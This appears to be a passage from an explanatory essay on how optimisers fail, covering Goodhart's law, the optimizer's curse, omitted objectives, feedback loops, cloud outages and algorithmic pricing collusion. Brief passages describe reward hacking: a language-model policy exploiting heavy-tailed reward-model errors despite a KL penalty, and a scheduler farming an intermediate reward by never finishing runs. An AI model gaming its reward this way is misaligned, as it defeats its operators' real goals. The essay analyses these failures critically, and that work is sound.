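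**Gaming by others** requires a second party with its own aims. Suppose a company takes GPUs away from any team whose utilisation falls below 70%. A team with real work for only half its GPUs can keep the rest busy by repeating old training runs. Utilisation and the electricity bill both rise, but the team produces nothing more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

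### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the gain. Suppose the GPU service tests 100 settings of its serving engine once each, and all of them are actually as fast as the default. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5%. The highest of 100 such errors is on average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, so the best-scoring setting appears on average 2.51 × 5% ≈ 12.5% faster than the default, even though it is no faster.

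| Equally good settings tested | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 30 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |

Choosing the highest of several measurements can introduce bias even when each measurement is unbiased by itself. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The spacing and the overestimate are both in standard deviations of the measurement error.

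| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a mistake in its simulation, the original paper reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at a distance of 1. As the options move apart, the curse therefore shrinks more slowly than the paper suggested.

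An experimenter can overestimate an option and still choose well. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on the estimate. Among 100 equally good settings, regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. The harm comes from using the estimate. If the GPU service runs at 90% utilisation and its operators wrongly believe its engine is 12.5% faster, they may remove a ninth of the GPUs to save money. Utilisation then rises to 101%, and the queue grows without limit.

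### How to correct for it

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011) sets out in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to combine each measurement with a prior, an estimate of how much options of this kind usually differ. If both the true gains and the measurement errors follow normal distributions, the corrected figure is

corrected gain = average gain + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (measured gain − average gain),

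where τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and σ that of the errors. Suppose the average gain is zero, σ is 5%, and the winner measured 15%. If the settings truly differ by about as much as the noise, τ is also 5% and the corrected gain is 7.5%. If τ is 10%, it is 12%. If the settings are all equally good, τ is zero and so is the corrected gain.

When all the measurements are equally noisy, the correction lowers the top option's estimate but doesn't change which option ranks first. It can change which ranks first when some options have been tested more than others. For example, one setting might gain 12% in a single trial while another averages a 9% gain over ten trials. With τ and σ both at 5%, the corrected gains are 6.0% and 8.2%, so the service should deploy the second.

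Tuners and pricing bandits that use an upper confidence bound favour uncertain options. This makes sense for choosing the next trial, because a trial reduces the uncertainty, but it is a poor way to choose what to deploy at the end.

Several readers of Muehlhauser's essay objected that the right prior is often unclear. With many options, it can be estimated from the data, because the variance of the measured gains is about τ² + σ². If repeated trials of one setting vary by 5% and the results of 100 different settings also vary by 5%, nearly all the variation is noise and τ is close to zero. If the 100 results vary by 7.1%, τ is about 5%. This is called a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later both used one.

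Companies that run many experiments have the same problem. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that the estimated effects of experiments Meta selects for launch are often too large, especially when the tests are too small to detect the effect reliably. Their method estimates the prior from data and adjusts the correction to each experiment. It removed more bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own experiments, though the company that built the method also evaluated it.

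An operator who distrusts priors can retest the winning setting and use only the new result, which is unbiased because it played no part in the choice. In the example of 100 equal settings, the retest shows a gain of zero on average. Retesting the ten best settings and choosing the one with the highest new result brings back some of the bias, with an apparent gain of 7.7% on the new data.

### When a higher score means a worse choice

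The correction above assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Under that assumption, a higher score always means a larger expected true gain, even after the correction. If true gains and errors are independent and have equal variance, on average half of a measured gain is real.

Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. A bug in an evaluator can produce similar errors. In a hypothetical case, a search generates 10,000 scheduling programs whose true gains over the current scheduler average zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. The evaluator measures these gains exactly for all but one program in 1,000, for which it reports a tenfold speed-up whatever the program does.

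| Minimum score to accept a program | Correctly measured programs that pass | Mismeasured programs that pass | Average true gain of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 227 | 10 | 11.4% |
| 15% | 13 | 10 | 9.4% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6% |

A demanding threshold removes the good programs and keeps the errors. An operator who accepts any program above 10% does well on average, but one who accepts only the best gets a random program.

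In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result about selecting options by a proxy score. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and only options scoring at least t are kept. If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V of the options kept approaches the average V of all options as t grows, so strong optimisation achieves no more than picking at random. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of the options kept grows without bound.

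They also studied a safeguard that AI laboratories use when they train a language model to score well on a learned reward. The laboratory subtracts a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the original model's. The penalty works poorly against heavy tails. Suppose errors above t have probability q under the original policy, and the new policy raises this to c/t. The average score rises by about c, and the divergence is roughly

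(c/t) × ln(c/(tq)).

With c = 10 and a heavy tail q = 1/t², the divergence is 0.09 at t = 1,000 and 0.00016 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain the same average score with almost no penalty by producing a larger error more rarely. With a light tail such as q = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence approaches 10 as t grows, so the penalty remains substantial.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models. Most of their samples looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Their guarantee of good results under light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value, an assumption they say seems false in practice.

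### Errors that depend on the goal

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form and drop the earlier requirement by letting the goal and the error influence each other.

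In the benign case both follow normal distributions. Let a be the variance of the goal, b that of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Among options whose score exceeds a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, 80% of a high score reflects the goal. As m rises, the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. A weak correlation among the top candidates therefore doesn't prove that the metric has stopped helping.

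Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse result even though every tail is light. This can happen when whatever inflates the metric also damages the goal, as with retries. When a service fails, users resend their requests, so GPUs doing no useful work can look the busiest.

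Their strong case combines a heavy-tailed error with a goal that has a light tail and a minimum of zero, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold m rises, the goal falls to its minimum. In their example, a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster. If the probability of an error above x shrinks in proportion to 1/x², the goal falls in proportion to 1/m², and if it shrinks in proportion to 1/x³, the goal falls in proportion to 1/m³. This result holds for one particular link between error and goal, so it doesn't give operators a general rule about tails. Operators also usually can't see the error, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails of real metrics as future work.

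### What happens to features the objective omits

An exact measurement can still mislead if it covers only part of what the operator values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world and an optimiser whose objective includes only J of them. The person prefers more of every feature, each feature has a minimum, and a shared limit constrains them all.

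Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at some point, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature it does count, so the point would not be the best one.

To apply this to the GPU service, suppose it now has ten GPUs divided between large and small customers, and the operator measures latency only for the large customers. Suppose also that x GPUs are worth 100 × √x dollars an hour to either group, so each extra GPU adds less value than the one before.

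| GPUs for large customers | GPUs for small customers | Value to large customers (measured) | Value to small customers (unmeasured) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $141 | $283 | $424 |
| 5 | 5 | $224 | $224 | $447 |
| 8 | 2 | $283 | $141 | $424 |
| 10 | 0 | $316 | $0 | $316 |

An optimiser that starts from the first row initially raises the total. By the last row, its score has more than doubled, but the total is a quarter lower than at the start. The problem is hard to notice because a trial that stopped at five GPUs each would have improved the total.

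The theorem alone does not prove harm, since an omitted feature may matter little. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes total value below any given level. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. These conditions are met if, along with some technical requirements, each further increase in a feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. The result then holds for every fixed objective that leaves something out, however good the search method.

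Each assumption suggests a case where the loss would be smaller. If large and small customers share one queue, the optimiser can't speed up one group by slowing the other, so small customers also benefit when it improves the measured service of large ones. If the small customers' pool has a minimum of two replicas, the optimiser stops at the third row of the table. An autoscaler with only a few available actions may also never get near the extreme. The theorem applies most strongly to an optimiser that has many options and no minimum set for the things it ignores.

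Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted features constant, an idea related to the impact penalties proposed for learned systems. The other is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the first row of the table these are the large customers' GPUs, and in the third row the small customers'. An operator who kept switching the objective would stay near the even split. The guarantee that this works requires the optimiser to move slowly compared with the revisions and to waste nothing. A wasteful optimiser could destroy a lot of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy in their model is to switch such an optimiser off at once.

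Revising the objective also requires the operator to see what it omits. The person in the model observes the full state of the world, including the omitted features. In the GPU service, the operator would have to check small customers' latency, even if it is never part of the score.

### Why adding terms can backfire

An operator who learns that a score omits something may add it with a small weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that this can be dangerous when the added feature matters only as a step towards something else. Suppose a scheduler earns 100 points for each finished training run, and a designer adds 5 points for every hour in which a run has all its GPUs reserved and is ready to finish. After each finished run, preparing the next takes about 50 hours. The scheduler then earns about 2 points an hour by finishing runs promptly, but 5 points an hour by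 keeping one ready and never finishing it.

Finishing runs earns about 2 points an hour, but holding one run in the ready state indefinitely earns 5, so the best policy under this score never finishes a run. The designer set the reward for this intermediate step at only a twentieth of the reward for finishing, but the scheduler can collect it continuously.

### Service targets as weights or as constraints

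A designer can handle a latency target by adding a weighted term for lateness to the score, or by making the target a constraint and minimising cost among the choices that meet it.

Suppose the GPU service receives 60 requests a second, or 216,000 an hour, and its SLO requires 99% to be on time. That allows 2,160 late requests an hour. Suppose the designer instead uses a weighted score, with a penalty of $0.0001 for each late request. If removing a replica saves $2 an hour and makes 10,000 more requests late, the added penalty is only $1, so the optimiser removes the replica and breaks the SLO. A penalty of $0.0003 would keep the replica at this load, but at another load it might be too low or needlessly high.

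Khilji and colleagues call the weighted version a category error because they see an SLO as a condition that the system must satisfy, so no saving elsewhere can make up for breaking it. Their evidence is about how weights hide behaviour. The learned autoscaler they retested had weights of 0.90 for meeting the SLO, 0.09 for resources and only 0.01 for its many configuration changes. Raising the last weight to 0.30 increased the lead of the simulator's bundled rule from 99 cost units to 487, but the ranking stayed the same at every weight they tried. They recommend reporting SLO violations, configuration changes, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

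The two approaches are closer than the phrase "category error" suggests. A common way to enforce a constraint is to adjust the weight until the target holds:

next weight = weight + η × (share of late requests − 1%), but never below 0.

This update has the same form as the excess-demand update, with lateness in place of demand. It adjusts the weight to the load instead of keeping it fixed in advance. However, the constraint can make the service overspend. If fixing the last few late requests would take five more GPUs, the weight rises until the service rents them, whether or not serving those requests on time is worth $10 an hour.

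Constraints are proxies too. The SLO in the example counts all requests together, so if small customers send 1% of the traffic, all their requests can be late while the service meets its target exactly. A separate target for small customers would fix that, but it would still cover only the groups and kinds of harm that somebody thought to measure. Shen and colleagues make the general point that tests are evidence that a choice meets its requirements only to the extent of their coverage.

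A search can exploit noise in a constraint as well as in a score. Suppose the latency target is 200 milliseconds, the measurement error is 10 milliseconds, and 100 cheap settings all have a true latency of 205 milliseconds. Each has a 31% chance of passing a single test, so about 31 pass and the optimiser deploys one. Averaging ten tests per setting cuts the number that pass to about six. Adding a safety margin helps more. If the ten-test average must be below 190 milliseconds, practically none of the 100 pass.

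A constraint works better when savings cannot make up for the harm, such as a killed job losing a week of unsaved work. For a delay of a few milliseconds, a penalty for each late request reflects the operator's interests more accurately than a hard limit at 200 milliseconds. In both cases, the operator must still monitor outcomes that neither the score nor the constraints include.

### Zillow Offers

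Zillow Offers, a well-known pricing failure, combined several of these mechanisms. The business, run by the American property website Zillow, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Its offers relied on algorithmic forecasts of the resale price. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business, after paying more for many homes than it now expected to sell them for. The losses ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

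Forecast errors alone need not cause such a loss, because overpayments and underpayments could cancel out. But owners choose whether to accept an offer, and they know things about their home that may be missing from the model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. They are more likely to accept when the offer is too high, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In an invented example, a company forecasts the value of homes worth $400,000 on average, with a standard error of $20,000. It offers $20,000 less than its forecast to protect itself. If owners know the true value and accept only offers above it, 16% accept, and the company overpays them by $10,500 on average. The margin reduces the number of purchases but does not make them profitable. Real sellers often accept less than their home is worth in return for a quick and certain sale, and this kind of business depends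 on such sellers.

An error shared by all the forecasts increases the losses. Suppose the market falls and every forecast in the example is $20,000 too high. Half the owners now accept, and the average overpayment rises to $16,000. The company buys three times as many homes and loses nearly five times as much. Managers who judge the business by how many homes it buys would think it was doing very well.

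People still dispute how much of the real loss was the algorithm's fault. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. According to press reports, managers had raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. A shortage of renovation workers also left homes unsold while the market changed. Separating these causes would require the model's forecast, the final offer and the resale price for each home. Comparing them would help show whether the algorithm's forecasts were too high or managers had made offers well above those forecasts.

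## Feedback loops between the optimiser and the system

An optimiser can go wrong even when its score is accurate and complete, because its actions change the system that produces the next reading. Adding replicas lowers utilisation, slow answers make users resend requests, and a price change can lead a rival to change its price. If the optimiser treats these effects as changes in outside demand, it can make a small error much larger.

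### Delay and overshoot

Suppose ten replicas run at 120% of the processor time reserved for them, and the target is 60%. The proportional rule multiplies the number of replicas by 120/60, which gives the correct total of 20. But new replicas take three periods to start, and until then the ten old ones still run at 120%. A naive autoscaler counts the replicas it has ordered as if they were already running, applies the same ratio to all 20, and raises the total to 40.

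| Period | Replicas working | Reading | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120% | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 120% | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 120% | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 30% | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 30% | 20 |

Twenty replicas would have been enough throughout. In the table, the autoscaler can cancel replicas that are still starting. If it could not, all 80 would start.

Each period of delay multiplies the order by the same ratio, so a slow start-up makes the error much larger. If a large language model takes ten minutes to start and readings come every 15 seconds, the delay lasts 40 periods. A load only 20% above target would then multiply the original order by 1.2⁴⁰, or nearly 1,500, unless the order reached a maximum first.

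Kubernetes avoids this by counting replicas that have not yet reported a measurement as idle. In period 1 it would average ten replicas at 120% and ten at zero, get 60%, and request no more replicas. A cooldown, like the one Amazon's autoscaler uses for the grammar-labelling model, is simpler but also delays the response to a genuine second surge.

Counting the replicas that are still starting doesn't help if the load reading is old. The reading was old in the tests by Khilji and colleagues when the unprotected rule swung between extremes. Each correction is then too big for the error that remains, as it is when a price step is too large.

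### Faults that look like changes in load

Many autoscalers infer load from processor use, which a fault can change while the load stays the same. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, measured how far such faults would mislead a scaling formula. Six virtual machines in Amazon's cloud ran a benchmark that imitates a social network, with five simulated users. Three machines had faults and three did not. Each run had 12.5 minutes of normal load, five minutes of the same load with a fault, and 2.5 minutes of normal load again.

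Park then calculated the machine size that the formula would recommend from the highest reading in a 15-minute window. These are the errors for one type of machine, Amazon's c5a.2xlarge, with a utilisation target of 85%:

| Fault | Effect on the processor | Error in recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| Disk stops responding for a time | Use rises towards 100% | More than 140% too high |
| Half the data packets between web server and database are lost | Retries and error logging add work | 69.1% too high |
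| Router adds 200 milliseconds of delay | Threads sit waiting for data, so use falls | 16.7% too low |

The disk fault wastes money on processing power that cannot repair a disk. The router fault could do more harm to users, because the formula recommends a smaller machine while the service is already slow. When Park calculated the number of replicas instead of the machine size, disk faults raised the monthly bill by as much as $258 and router faults cut it by $103–138.

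With a 50% target, the largest errors in machine size fell to around 20%. But when the formula set the number of replicas, faults affected cost more at the lower target. The 50% target was closer to normal processor use, so smaller disturbances were enough to trigger an extra replica.

Part of the 140% error comes from Park's formula, which multiplies the current size by (2 × peak − target). Suppose an eight-processor machine normally peaks at 66%, and a fault pushes the peak to 100%. With an 85% target, the formula recommends 3.8 processors without the fault and 9.2 with it, an increase of 145%. A proportional rule would give 6.2 and 9.4, an increase of 52%. The formula also uses the single highest reading, which makes it sensitive to short faults. Autopilot's percentiles for processor time would react much less to a five-minute fault.

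The test bed was small, and Park never resized any machines. Park assumed in the calculation that new capacity would be available at once, so the study measures the optimiser's first mistake but not its consequences. Park suggests checking a second signal, such as disk activity or network delay, before scaling, but did not test this.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a brief event overloads a system, and the overload continues after the event ends because the overload itself creates extra work or reduces capacity. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. They call the event the "trigger" and the process that prolongs the overload the "sustaining effect".

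Retries are a common sustaining effect. Suppose the hypothetical GPU service has ten replicas that can together answer 100 requests a second, and 80 new requests arrive each second. A client that gets no answer within a second resends its request, up to twice. The replicas process requests in order, including those that clients have already abandoned.

If five replicas fail for one second, 30 requests queue up, and the queue clears within two seconds of their return. If the five fail for five seconds, the queue becomes so long that every answer arrives too late. Clients then send each request three times, so 240 requests arrive per second. All ten replicas are working again, but they can handle only 100 per second, so the queue keeps growing. Utilisation is 100%, but no client receives an answer in time.

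The service can now recover on its own only if new requests fall below about 33 a second, because above that rate three attempts at each request exceed its capacity. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) call a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a trigger could cause a lasting failure. The invented service is vulnerable between about 33 and 100 requests a second, and whether it fails depends on the size and duration of the trigger.

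Staying out of the vulnerable range is expensive. To remain stable at 80 requests a second, the service would need 24 replicas, which would lower utilisation from 80% to 33% and raise the cost per thousand requests from $0.069 to $0.167. Charapko, a co-author of *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, notes that avoiding this range often requires a lot of spare capacity and is sometimes impossible. An optimiser that minimises cost will therefore tend to move a service into the vulnerable range unless its objective or constraints account for the risk.

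Caches can have the same effect. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. If the overloaded database then answers too late for the results to be stored, the cache stays nearly empty and the overload can sustain itself.

An autoscaler can end a retry storm or make it worse, depending on its metric. In the invented GPU service, a rule that targets 60% utilisation would raise the number of replicas to 17 and then, because those would also be fully busy, to 29. Those 29 could handle all 240 requests a second and clear the queue, after which about half would be surplus. A rule based on successful answers could instead remove replicas, because almost no requests would be answered successfully.

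Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 likely metastable failures, then described another from inside Twitter. They concluded that such failures had caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers recovered by directly reducing the load in over 55% of cases. Many outages lasted between 4 and 10 hours. The sample consists of failures serious enough for a public report, and some reports lacked detail, so it shows that these failures recur but not how often.

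In one of these failures, on 7 December 2021, adding capacity at AWS exposed a hidden software bug. The bug caused a surge in load, which retries then sustained. The outage lasted more than nine hours and affected internal name lookup and authorisation, which run with AWS's monitoring on a separate internal network (AWS, 2021).

On his blog, Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such loops well. Newer work tries to predict when a particular service is vulnerable. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing models, simulators and emulated services to do this in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) analyses which queue sizes, arrival rates, service rates and retry policies can produce a self-sustaining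 retry storm.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation involved, which updates address records, manages servers and checks whether machines are healthy. It consists of conventional programs, not machine learning.

The outage began in the system that manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans to the address records.

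1. **Before 11:48 pm**, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it repeated no such check before writing, and by then the result was out of date.
2. **At 11:48 pm**, DynamoDB's regional address record became empty. Another Enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The late Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that old plan. This left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.
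3. **By 2:25 am**, engineers had restored the address information. In the meantime, AWS's system for managing physical servers had been losing its leases, the time-limited records that let it control each server, because renewing them required DynamoDB.
4. **After 2:25 am**, the server manager tried to set up new leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS could start few new virtual machines, although existing ones kept running.
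5. **At 4:14 am**, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the server manager, which emptied its queues. All leases were back by 5:28 am.
6. **From 5:30 am**, some load balancers, which distribute traffic across machines, had connection errors. New machines had entered service before their network settings arrived, so health checks alternately failed and passed. The automation repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back. This overloaded the checking system and triggered a failover that removed more capacity.
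7. **At 9:36 am**, engineers turned off automatic failover, and the load balancers recovered. AWS dates the end of the whole event to 2:20 pm.

AWS calls the server manager's failure a "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because, even after DynamoDB was working again, the server manager could not recover until engineers reduced its load. They had no established procedure for this and tried several measures first.

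The load balancers' problem was closer to the misread telemetry in Park's study, but here the automation acted on the readings and made them worse. Failed health checks also took machines out of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS still had trouble starting replacements, so parts of Lambda had too little capacity.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and better throttling based on queue length. A learned optimiser could face the same stale information and overloaded queues, but this outage is not evidence of how often such optimisers fail.

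### Predictions that change their own data

A forecast can also alter the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The resulting change in the data can look as if it had an outside cause, and the usual response is to retrain the model.

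Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ the loss, which measures prediction error. Retraining chooses

next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ′) over data Z from D(θ).

If retraining returns the same θ, the model is performatively stable, which means that no other model does better on the data this one produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

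ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that it has only one minimum. Its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a cloud provider publishes a forecast of evening load, and customers move flexible jobs away from hours it expects to be busy. Each new forecast equals the last observed load. With squared error as the loss, the smoothness constant β equals the strong-convexity constant γ, so retraining converges if ε, the size of the change in load per unit change in forecast, is below 1. Suppose load is either 150 − 0.5 × forecast or 220 − 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 100 would be correct in both cases, but the first forecast is 60. In the first case, ε is 0.5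 and the next forecasts are 120, 90 and 105, which approach 100. In the second, ε is 1.2 and they are 148, 42 and 169, which move further from 100.

| Retrainings | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Forecast, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 120 | 148 |
| 2 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 105 | 169 |
| 4 | 98 | 17 |

The errors halve with each retraining when the reaction is weaker, but grow by a fifth when it is stronger. Using more data for each retraining would not stop that growth.

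Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions on the loss or on ε does not hold. Their simplest example has no stable model. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if the forecast is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best forecast is ½, even though it is always off by ½.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from the optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces. They proved an upper limit on the distance between the two, but the limit is loose when the loss changes steeply with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, including one in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data.

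A stable forecast can also be accurate but bad for the operator. Suppose 100 customers want a service each hour, the operator provides capacity for exactly the number forecast, and the records count only the customers served. If the forecast is 60, the operator serves 60 customers and the records match the forecast. Any forecast up to 100 is stable for the same reason. If the operator instead provides 10% more capacity than forecast, the records show 66 customers, then about 73, and the forecast reaches 100 after six retrainings. If the records also counted the customers turned away, the forecast would reach 100 after one retraining.

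The convergence theorem assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails if customers remember past forecasts or find new ways to react. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their experiments but simulated how applicants respond, so the experiments don't show how large ε is for a real lender.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis of retraining to neural networks by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Operators also need to know whether their model caused a change in the data, a problem that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses.

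### The $23.7 million book

Two optimisers can form a loop when each reacts to the other's output. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, cost $1,730,045.91 on Amazon, while used copies started at $35.54. Amazon let outside booksellers set prices with algorithms that took competitors' prices into account (The Register, 2011).

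Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the two sellers' rules from their listed prices. About once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At one round a day, prices double in about three days and rise tenfold in under ten. The rules fit the recorded prices closely. Applying them for eight rounds to $3,536,675.57, a price Eisen saw early on, gives about $23.70 million, and the recorded price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97.

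Each rule could have made sense to the seller that used it. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed a price well above profnath's. Its many good reviews might persuade some customers to pay more. Whatever the sellers' motives, prices rise without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Because profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have made prices rise.

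Neither rule learned from experience or depended on whether anyone bought the book. The spiral therefore differs from learned collusion, in which pricing algorithms find high prices that earn the sellers more profit. A maximum price in either seller's software would have stopped the spiral.

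## When competing sellers all use pricing algorithms

Some pricing algorithms, unlike the two booksellers' rules, reach high prices that are profitable, even without being told to cooperate or exchanging messages. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than the price competing sellers would reach in a single round of competition.

Most experiments on this subject use a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In its basic form, two sellers set prices at the same moment, and each unit costs them $1. Let A(p) = exp((2 − p)/0.25). Out of 100 potential customers, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r serves

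100 × A(p) / (A(p) + A(r) + 1).

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these profits per round:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.662 | $1.925 | $41.17 | $20.09 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The second is what a monopolist who owned both sellers would choose. Researchers place results between these two with the profit gain,

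Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at monopoly. If each seller earns $30, Δ is 0.67. It turns negative if prices fall too low, but also if they rise so far that customers leave.

High prices are fragile because a seller that undercuts its rival gains $7.42 in that round, as the third row shows. But if the rival responds with one round at the competitive price before both return to $1.925, the undercutter loses $11.45 in the punishment round. The cut was then a mistake unless the undercutter cares little about the future. Economists reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by the threat of such punishment.

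### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a in state s, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

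new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × highest Q in the next state),

where α sets how fast it learns and γ is the discount factor. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. It knows nothing about demand or about its rival's program.

The programs consistently settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over several rounds both gradually returned to the old level. Collusion weakened as the researchers added sellers, but remained substantial with three or four.

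Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test with their own Q-learners, which reached a profit gain of 0.86. One round after one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller ended up worse off. Even without collusion, a rival maximising only its next-round profit would have cut its price by 0.29–0.44 times as much.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

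High prices alone don't prove that sellers are punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues point to an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. Learners with no memory of past rounds cannot punish, yet they restricted output even more than learners with a memory, probably because they had failed to find the best strategy.

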